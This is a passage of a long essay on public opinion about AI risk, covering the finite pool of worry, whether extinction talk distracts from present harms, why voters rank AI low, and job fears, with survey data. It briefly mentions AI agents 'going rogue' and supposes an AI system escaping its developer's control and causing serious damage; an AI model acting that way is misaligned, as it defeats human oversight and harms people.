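Psychologists call this idea the finite pool of worry. It goes back to Linville and Fischer (1991), who studied whether people prefer emotional events to happen together or apart. They argued that people have limited emotional resources and therefore generally prefer to spread such events out. Someone who has just lost her job would rather hear about a broken boiler next week than now. In their model these resources renew, so by then she should be able to cope with the boiler. Their claim about timing therefore doesn't imply that one long-running worry keeps all the others down for years.

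In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change. She warned that vivid descriptions of the effects of global warming might make people take it more seriously, but might also make them less concerned about other risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, Americans became more concerned about terrorism and seemed to become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties.

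In its strictest form, the hypothesis is that a person's worries add up to a fixed total: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = W. If her worry about war rises by 2 points, her other worries must fall by a total of 2 points. Her worry about AI could fall by the full 2 points, or 20 worries could each fall by 0.1 points, a change too small for most surveys to detect. Across a population, a shock such as a pandemic should lower average worry about other dangers, especially among the people it worries most.

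Rankings can't test this, because one problem can rise only if another falls. Researchers need separate ratings of each danger.

Comparing different people can't settle the question either. Suppose Ana has a total of 16 points of worry and Ben has 6. In January, Ana gives 8 points each to war and AI, and Ben gives 3 to each. Then a war breaks out, and by March Ana gives 11 points to war and 5 to AI, while Ben gives 5 and 1. Both now worry less about AI, as the hypothesis predicts. But in both months Ana worries more than Ben about both dangers, so researchers surveying people like them would find that those who worry more about one also worry more about the other.

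A negative correlation can be just as misleading. A farmer whose fields often flood may fear the weather, and a neighbour on higher ground who exports everything may fear taxes, even if neither has reached a limit on how much they can worry. A proper test has to follow the same people over time.

### Fourteen farmers

Weber's main evidence on climate came from a small study in Argentina. In *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004), Hansen, Marx and Weber asked 14 farmers to plan the crops for two imaginary pieces of land and to rate their worry about four risks from 0 to 10. The farmers then received a forecast of a very dry spring and repeated the exercise. The table shows their average ratings, with totals added.

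| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertilizer and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 |

Worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although the forecast had nothing to do with politics. Hansen and colleagues took this as some evidence of a finite pool of worry. But worry about politics fell by only half a point, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. All the farmers saw the forecast in the second round, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

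Worry about input prices is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. It rose by 1.8 points, twice as much as worry about the climate, and total worry rose by 8%, which could not happen if the pool were fixed. Weber later reported the changes for climate and politics but not for input prices.

The farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. Neither is statistically significant by the usual test, because with only 14 people a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53. Even a stronger correlation couldn't show that either worry displaced the other, because it would still compare different people.

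### Recessions

A recession gives millions of people a new worry at about the same time. During the financial crisis, concern about the climate fell as much in Europe as in the United States between April 2008 and September 2009 (Scruggs and Benegal, *Declining public concern about climate change*, 2012). In 2008, between 60% and 65% of Gallup's American respondents agreed that global warming was imminent, that the news did not exaggerate it and that scientists agreed about it. By 2010, only about 50% did (Energy Daily, *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession*, 2012). The similar fall in Europe makes it unlikely that American party politics was the main cause. Scruggs attributes the shift mainly to concern about the economy (UConn Today, *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession, UConn Study Finds*).

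A drop of 10 to 15 percentage points is large, but these questions measured belief, not worry. Someone too worried about other things to worry about the climate should still be able to say that the planet is warming. The review *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change* proposes a different explanation, motivated reasoning, in which people who want to put the economy first adjust their other opinions to fit, for example by deciding that the climate problem is less serious than they had thought.

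The review also reports that a person's own income or job status has only a limited effect on climate attitudes, at least in most developed countries. That counts against a finite pool of worry. If the pool were finite, people who lost their jobs would have been the first to stop worrying about the climate, because they had the most new worries. A country's general economic mood seems to matter more than private troubles.

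During a recession, people may play down climate change because climate policy can look like an expense they can't afford. This kind of motivated reasoning need not reduce belief in AI risk, since limits on AI can seem to protect jobs.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 was a much better test because it was sudden, frightening and hard to ignore. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans.

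In the middle of the lockdown, 55% of these people called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% said the opposite. They were evenly divided on which was the bigger threat to the United Kingdom's future.

A very loose version of the hypothesis could still be true. If fear of the virus drew a little from each of 20 or 30 other worries, a drop of a tenth of a point is about what one would expect. But a pool that large would hardly matter in practice, because even a pandemic would barely lower concern about anything else. Climate protests and the Australian wildfires between the two surveys may also have raised concern about climate change and hidden a larger fall. The survey questions were about how serious climate change was, so they did not directly measure how much people worried about it.

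People's topics of conversation changed far more than their views. Evensen and colleagues also analysed almost 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, a drop of 56%. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, likewise found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. They considered this consistent with a finite pool of worry, but the number of tweets is a better measure of attention than of worry, because people can stop tweeting about a danger they still fear.

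In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether people have a limited amount of worry and whether they have a limited amount of attention. In the United States, Italy and China, as people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A large survey that followed Americans over time confirmed the result.

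One objection is that people may see the pandemic and climate change as related, so that fear of one increases fear of the other and hides any limit on total worry. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* reports that this could not fully explain why the two worries rose together. An early poster on the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), described the same pattern for terrorism, which has little to do with a virus. Attention to terrorism fell, but worry about it did not.

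Not every study agrees. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research in which climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. It also describes an experiment in which Europeans became less supportive of climate policies after reading about COVID-19 or Russian military aggression. However, a drop in support for a policy is closer to a change in priority than in worry, and people can reasonably want to deal with a war first.

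### War

In Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own study, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in Ukraine in September and October 2023 and asked how much the war had affected their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Just over half answered 10, meaning that their lives had changed completely. Of these, 56% were highly concerned about bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who answered 5 or less.

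This is the opposite of what the finite pool hypothesis predicts. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a severe crisis may make people more alert to other dangers, because it destroys their belief that the world is safe. But their survey has the same weakness as the farmers' correlations: some people are more anxious than others, and some give higher answers to every question, so worry about war and worry about the climate could go together even if the war had reduced everyone's worry about the climate. No one surveyed the same people before the invasion. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, cites other work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed.

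### Worry without attention

There is better evidence for a limit on attention than for a limit on worry. A day has only 24 hours and a news bulletin has room for only a few stories, but worry does not take up time in the same way. Someone who read about climate change every week in 2019 may have read nothing about it for three months in 2020 and still have told an interviewer that it frightened them as much as ever.

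Similarly, during a war, just as many people could remain worried about AI but stop reading about it, talking about it or asking candidates about it. That would matter most for catastrophic AI risk, because the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe takes time to follow.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have made a similar argument about AI, saying that talk of extinction draws attention away from people the technology already harms, for example through biased decisions or fake pornographic images. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in a 2023 *Scientific American* article for focusing on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype", in the words of its headline. These critics also argue that speculation about future systems serves the interests of technology companies.

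The journal *Nature* took a similar position in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes the line "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editors wanted serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues make a related argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human.

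The critics could be right about institutions but wrong about the public. A government office with five staff may have to choose between studying biased hiring software and studying loss of control over AI, while a voter can worry about both.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people. There were 3,000 participants in February 2024, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June. Half of the May participants were British, and everyone else in the three experiments was American. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, so they could not choose a convenient hypothesis after seeing the data.

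Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

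| Rating | Experiment (2024) | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
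| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would have fallen below 0.05 by chance even if no headline had changed anyone's mind. The adjusted values correct for this.

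If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harm, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. The other fell by 0.42 points in May, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This may be because biased software seems less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. But the fall did not reappear in June, when more people took part, so it may well have been chance.

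People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although a catastrophe for humanity would be worse than misinformation by almost any measure. Perhaps they judged each harm against others of its kind. If so, the ratings are only a rough guide to how people would compare the two.

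*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as support for a broader claim that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The 0.18-point rise in February fits that claim, but the later experiments give it little support. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one harm from AI also tended to worry about the others, but that could be because some people are more anxious than others.

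### What the experiments could not measure

Participants read the headlines once, so the experiments can't show what years of such news would do. The three ratings are about what AI might cause and how much it would matter, so they measure concern only indirectly. The participants were balanced by sex and political views, but they came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and may not have been typical of the public.

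A more basic problem is that the experiments could not detect a loss of attention. The researchers showed participants the headlines without displacing any other story. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may replace one about a man whom police arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match. Readers then never see the second article, which might have made them more worried about face recognition.

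The experiments also did not measure research funding or lawmakers' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction, treating the results as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

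### AI, inflation and the Iran war

Recent American polls provide a rough test of whether other worries push out worry about AI. Concern about AI grew in Pew's surveys during the years when inflation led YouGov's list of issues. That would be hard to explain if people had a fixed amount of worry, unless they had become much less worried about something else.

The Iran war allows a comparison over a shorter period. Between July and September 2026, the shares of Americans naming war in the Middle East and living costs both rose in Gallup's polls, but the share naming technology did not fall. So few people named technology that this proves little, and warnings about AI agents going rogue could have raised that share while the war held it down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, most Americans still said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. None of these polls followed the same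 people over time, so they are weaker evidence than the British survey during the pandemic.

Attention to catastrophic AI risk seems to have been low even without a new crisis to displace it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that a steady share of people in various polls, about 60%, were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after the extinction statement of May 2023 and the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about other harms instead, but the search figures are still informative. If a war or a pandemic were the main reason people didn't look into the danger, searches should have risen in quieter months.

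## Why do people who think AI could end humanity give it low priority?

Many people who tell pollsters that AI could end humanity probably hold that belief weakly and expect the danger to come late, if at all. This is the best-supported explanation for the poll by The Argument, in which 27% of American voters thought extinction by AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. People may also feel powerless, see no point in studying the subject or prefer not to think about death, but the evidence for these explanations is weaker. None of the explanations applies only to the poor. This fits an April 2023 survey of 2,444 US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which daily worry about AI varied little between demographic groups.

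### How firm is the belief?

People can answer a survey question about extinction in five seconds without ever having thought about the subject. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions every two years and found that many switched sides as if at random. He called such answers non-attitudes.

Answers about extinction show some of the same signs. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about nine things that might end the human race. For six of them, the table shows the percentage who thought each was at least somewhat likely to do so and the percentage at least somewhat concerned about it.

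| Possible cause | Likely (%) | Concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70 | 66 |
| World war | 67 | 66 |
| Act of God | 62 | 42 |
| AI | 44 | 46 |
| Inability to have children | 36 | 31 |
| Alien invasion | 25 | 25 |

YouGov asked the same people how concerned they were about the end of the human race before it named any cause, and only 43% were concerned. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear the end of humanity, so at least 23% of respondents contradicted themselves or changed their minds within a few minutes.

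A quarter of respondents said they were concerned about aliens ending humanity, which suggests that people readily say they are concerned. Most Americans thought God might well end the human race, but fewer were concerned about it. Expecting humanity to end is quite common, and it doesn't necessarily make people want the government to act.

Estimates for AI also depend heavily on the time frame. YouGov set no deadline, and 44% thought extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely. In the same month, Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Some of the difference may come from the answer options, since Rethink Priorities let people who saw a small risk answer "slightly likely". When people had to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

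Asking for numbers instead of words doesn't solve the problem. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) asked 825 US adults when AI might become able to feel or perceive things. People who had to give a probability for 2100 gave a median of 60%. People who had to name the year when the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2075, which implies a much higher probability for 2100. However, the second group could not answer "never", and the difference disappeared once the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers. The question was also not about extinction, but people have probably given the two subjects about equally little thought.

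Concern about extinction by AI has nevertheless been stable. Earlier in April 2023, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about it just after mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 46% were concerned. The share was also 46% in the later poll, which left out that introduction. In April 2026, YouGov found 45%, with another 18% unsure. Many people could have changed their minds in both directions without changing the totals, but such stable results make it unlikely that the answers are entirely meaningless.

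Perhaps the answers reflect a general unease about AI more than a belief about extinction. In the Rethink Priorities survey, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it in daily life. Expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry. Overall, 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all. There was little sign that people were hiding stronger beliefs to avoid looking foolish. Their median guess was that 13% of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, not far above the actual 9%.

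Beliefs about extinction can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares found that after one evening event at Harvard, 60% of attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. The audience was unusually interested in AI, so the beliefs of people who would never attend such a talk may be even less firm, or harder to influence.

### Later, and to other people

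People can firmly believe in a danger and still think it can wait. Assuming respondents answered consistently, more than half of those who told Rethink Priorities that extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years did not expect it within ten. They can reasonably put this year's cost of living first.

Many people expect the technology itself much sooner. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants strict limits on advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% expected AI to match experts within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Two thirds thought advanced AI was likely to do "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it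 without proper safeguards. Those respondents could still hope that someone will provide the safeguards, and by significant harm they could mean mass unemployment rather than extinction.

If half of Americans already expect superhuman AI within five years, they can't be ignoring the danger mainly because they think progress is slow. This is a problem for a popular explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people underestimate how quickly AI will improve because they are bad at imagining exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, and most people would guess far less.

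A better-known theory, proposed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, is that people think more abstractly about anything that seems unlikely, far away in time or space, or likely to happen to someone very different from themselves. A year before a friend's wedding, you think about love and celebration, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there. Extinction by AI would seem distant in several of these ways, so people might accept that it could happen without ever picturing it.

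The evidence for this theory has become much weaker. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. For each everyday action, participants chose between a description of its purpose and a description of its concrete steps. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more abstract their answers were when the actions seemed distant.

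| Kind of distance | Original study | Large replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Other people | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | – | 0.03 |

The result for other people was the opposite of the prediction, but it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how positive the descriptions sounded, since the abstract ones also sounded more positive. Only the effect of time was statistically significant in the predicted direction, and it was less than a tenth of the original size.

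Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They complained of inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reported a reanalysis and a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. Even if they are right, the theory is about how abstractly people think, not how much they care. The simpler idea that people put off distant problems doesn't depend on the theory.

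Studies of attitudes toward AI don't show that distance makes people calmer. *The AI Constraints Paradox*, an analysis of more than 220,000 YouTube comments, found that people were more positive about AI for personal use, such as apps, than about its use in society, such as automating jobs. But losing a job is worse than using an app, however distant either is, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of distance.

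People seem to expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. This gap makes sense for a retired person thinking about jobs, but much less sense for extinction, which would kill her too. Since 45% of the same respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, many of them must expect extinction to happen after their deaths, think it unlikely, or have never connected the two questions.

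Age differences give some support to the first possibility. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, while concern about nuclear weapons did not differ by age. A nuclear war could start tomorrow, but an 80-year-old may expect to die before AI becomes dangerous. However, the age gap was about as large for asteroids and aliens, so young people may just be more worried about extinction in general.

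### Ten hours of reading

People may also avoid learning about AI risk because they would gain almost nothing from it. In *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs called most citizens' ignorance of politics "a highly rational response to the facts of political life", because one vote almost never decides an election. This idea is now known as rational ignorance.

A voter's gain from following an issue is the chance that her vote changes the outcome, multiplied by the benefit if it does, minus the cost of becoming informed. Suppose she needs ten hours of reading to judge the candidates' policies on AI and could earn $25 an hour in that time, so becoming informed costs her $250. Suppose the better president would reduce her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, which she values at $100,000. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the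 probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that an American voter had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Her expected benefit is therefore $100,000 / 60,000,000, or about a sixth of a cent. In New Mexico, where a vote was about six times as likely to be decisive, it would be one cent. At the average odds, electing the better president would have to be worth $15 billion to her to justify the reading.

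Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan objected that voters may also care about other people, in which case B grows with the population. In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that unless an election's result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than 1/n, where n is the number of voters. If the better candidate is worth b dollars to each of n people, the expected benefit is roughly (1/n) × n × b = b, however large the country is. This applies to elections decided by a single national count, but the same reasoning works with the American odds of 1 in 60 million. The table assumes that 340 million Americans would each benefit as much as our voter.

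| Whose benefit she counts | B | p × B | Gain after $250 of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own | $100,000 | $0.0017 | −$250 |
| Everyone's, with each stranger worth a thousandth of herself | $34 billion | $567 | $317 |
| Everyone's equally | $34 trillion | $567,000 | about $567,000 |

Downs' argument depends mainly on voters being self-interested, and even a little concern for strangers can overturn it. But these figures hold only if reading would certainly change her vote from the worse candidate to the better one. If the chance of that were one in ten, the expected benefit in the second row would fall to $57, and she would be better off not reading. In *Knowledge about Ignorance*, Somin (2006) similarly argues that it is often rational to vote but irrational to become well informed.

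Another objection is that voters' ignorance is rational only if they know how small their influence is. Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes, Rational No* (2013) points out that someone who thinks her vote matters a great deal has no reason to avoid learning about politics. If she remains ignorant anyway, her ignorance must have another cause.

Rational ignorance helps explain why few people study AI risk, but it doesn't explain well why people who already believe in the risk rank it low, since choosing AI from a pollster's list takes no effort. Ignorance could still have an indirect effect, because people who have never studied a danger are less likely to think of it. Downs noted that everyone gets some information free, by talking with friends or listening to the radio on the way to work. Shoppers learn about inflation this way every week, while the argument about losing control of AI takes some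 effort to find and follow.

### No say and little trust

Most Americans felt in 2025 that they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*. The website New Space Economy (2025) puts the share at 57%, compared with 13% who felt they had a great deal or quite a bit of control. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%. In health care, 53% felt in June 2026 that they had little or no say over AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*.

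These questions are about ordinary uses of AI, such as a chatbot at the bank. Someone may feel unable to avoid the chatbot but still think Congress could stop a company from building a dangerous system. In early 2026, 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, which suggests that they don't think regulation is useless.

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) surveyed 2,911 adults and held five focus groups. According to the website of Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* project, in Britain, too, most people wanted stronger government action on AI (85%), but 80% did not trust the government to manage it. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI: "It’s for those people up there. It’s not for us."

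People often give high priority to problems they can't solve, so powerlessness alone can't explain why AI ranks so low. No single voter can lower inflation or end political corruption, yet both rank far above AI in American polls. Powerlessness better explains inaction, since a person who distrusts both the companies and the government may see no point in writing to either.

Voters also have little reason to choose a candidate because of AI if they see no difference between the parties on it. In August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Because their voters want similar things, candidates from both parties may sound alike on the subject.

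### Waiting for the experts to agree

Experts disagree publicly about whether AI could end humanity, and people who can't judge the arguments may decide to wait until the experts agree. It is hard to tell how many people reason this way. The closest test is an experiment in YouGov's 2023 poll, which randomly assigned people one of three questions about a six-month pause on some AI development.

| Question | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
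|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57 | 22 |
| Technology leaders' fears | 61 | 19 |
| Their fears and the critics' reply | 60 | 20 |

The critics' reply made almost no difference to support for a pause. The experiment had only about 330 people in each group, so it could have missed an effect of several points. Supporting a pause is also much easier than putting AI ahead of health care. Still, if disagreement were a strong reason to wait, support should have fallen more once people heard the other side.

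Disagreement among experts isn't a good reason to ignore a danger. If half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other half at zero, a person who trusts both groups equally should put it at 5%. Waiting makes sense only if clear evidence will probably arrive in time to act on it.

### Looking away

Some people may believe in the danger but avoid thinking about it because it frightens them. Trippenbach and colleagues base this explanation on terror management theory, which holds that people dismiss or avoid reminders of death to protect themselves. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and the messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Avoidance could explain this result, but so could disbelief, because messages about a danger that seems far-fetched would also do badly.

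Other evidence in the same paper suggests that death itself isn't what puts people off. In August 2025, news stories linked a teenager's suicide to his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, then rose, even though a child's death is a very painful subject for parents. Trippenbach and colleagues say this happened because parents can easily imagine losing a child. That is probably right, but it implies that people's interest depends on how easily they can imagine a danger, and fear of death may have little to do with it.

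Public attention to nuclear war in the 1980s is the closest comparison. Fiske found that Americans reported fear when interviewers raised the subject but seldom thought about it otherwise. In 1983 the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made an issue more important to the public. If people had ignored nuclear war mainly out of dread, a film full of death should have made them turn away. Trippenbach and colleagues say Americans could relate to nuclear war because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. No city has been through an AI catastrophe, so viewers would find a film about one harder to relate to.

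Fiske's results also fit the less dramatic explanation that people seldom think about anything that doesn't come up in their day. Tenants have a due date and a letter from the landlord to remind them about rent, but extinction by AI comes with no such reminders, so people can forget about it without trying to avoid it.

Fatalism, like avoidance, would lead people to give the risk low priority. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone, whatever governments do, has no reason to make it a political priority. Most polls can't identify such people because they measure whether respondents think extinction is likely, but not whether they think anyone could prevent it.

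### Would clear evidence change this?

The explanations imply different reactions to clear evidence of danger, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and doing serious damage. If people give AI low priority because they only half believe in the danger, or think it is decades away, such an event should raise its priority quickly. The same is true if they are waiting for experts to agree and the event settles the experts' disagreement.

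If rational ignorance is the explanation, the change should be smaller. One vote would still be very unlikely to decide anything, so few people would have a selfish reason to spend ten hours reading. But they would learn about the event from the news without trying, and might rank AI higher without understanding it much better. People who feel powerless might only become more resigned, unless a candidate offered a plan they believed in. Those who avoid the subject out of fear might try even harder not to think about it.

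AI became far more capable between April 2023 and April 2026, but the share of Americans concerned that it would end the human race did not rise in YouGov's polls. Quinnipiac reported a higher figure in September, but its question was worded differently, so it isn't evidence of a rise. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Lakshya Jain, worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a priority for voters. People may respond to what they can already see. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

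## When does AI become a matter of jobs and household bills?

AI stops competing with the cost of living for people's attention once they blame it for a lost job or a higher bill. Whether they blame it depends largely on how easily they can see the connection. Americans can see data centers going up near their homes, and far more of them fear losing work to AI than have lost it so far. But people who can no longer find a cheap phone probably won't blame AI, although it is a main cause.

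### Fear of losing work

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers in August 2026 worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete. The share had risen from 13% in 2017 to 22% in 2023, then slipped to 20% in 2025. The question is about technology in general, but AI is the obvious reason for the latest jump.

This fear varies more by age than by education, and it is not mainly a fear of poorer workers. Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the same survey, reports a gap of only four percentage points between workers with and without college degrees. More than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over.

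Fear is also common in some well-paid industries. *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era* (Prenori, 2026) reports a survey by the testing organisation ETS in which 58% of US workers feared becoming obsolete in the future workforce. The share was 74% in technology and 73% in financial services. These figures are much higher than Gallup's, probably because "the future workforce" can cover a whole career, while Gallup asked people about their current job.

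In some polls, people with less education seem more worried about AI replacing their jobs. One was a June poll of registered voters, described in AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll* (2026), in which roughly 40% of those with a high-school education or less were very concerned.

People can also worry about a loss without expecting it. In February, only 18% of US workers told Gallup that technology was likely to eliminate their jobs within five years, up from 15% in 2025, as LatestLY (2026) reports. Some of the 27% probably worry about losing their job even though they think it's unlikely.

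### How many jobs has AI taken?

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts about 208,000 US layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, or roughly one for every 800 American workers. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that only about 1,200 of these layoffs came in October 2026, compared with an average of about 5,000 a month over the whole period. The count depends on the reasons companies give for their layoffs. A company may blame AI because that sounds better than weak sales, or may not mention AI because it doesn't want the publicity.

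Goldman also counts 319,000 new jobs building data centers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). These jobs last only until the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, so it would be a mistake to subtract the job losses from this figure and conclude that AI has created 111,000 jobs.

Layoff counts also miss people whom companies never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research and policy groups, that the economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth between 2005 and 2019 would imply. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain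 part of the gap. The 2005–2019 trend is also a guess about what would have happened without AI.

The shortfall in employment is largest among young people. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level. This makes younger workers' high level of worry easier to understand. But Goldman found that among people who lose a job, those aged 35 and older suffer most, and that finding new work takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

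Goldman thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers, which would be about 15 million Americans, or some 70 times the layoffs counted so far. The bank expects most of these cuts in the next recession, because companies have tended to hold off on such cuts until a downturn (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The latest jobs figures show no sign of a recession. The United States added 165,000 jobs in October, about 70,000 of them in professional and business services, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026).

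Someone whose job is fairly safe can still have good reason to fear losing it if another would be hard to find. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, report that new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. Yet Americans put their chance of finding another job within three months of losing theirs at 46%. In Pew's survey that autumn, 48% of adults were very concerned that people who want work can't find it, up from 27% in July 2022. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Many people may well connect the two concerns, but the survey can't show whether AI caused the rise in concern about finding work.

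### Call centers and data work

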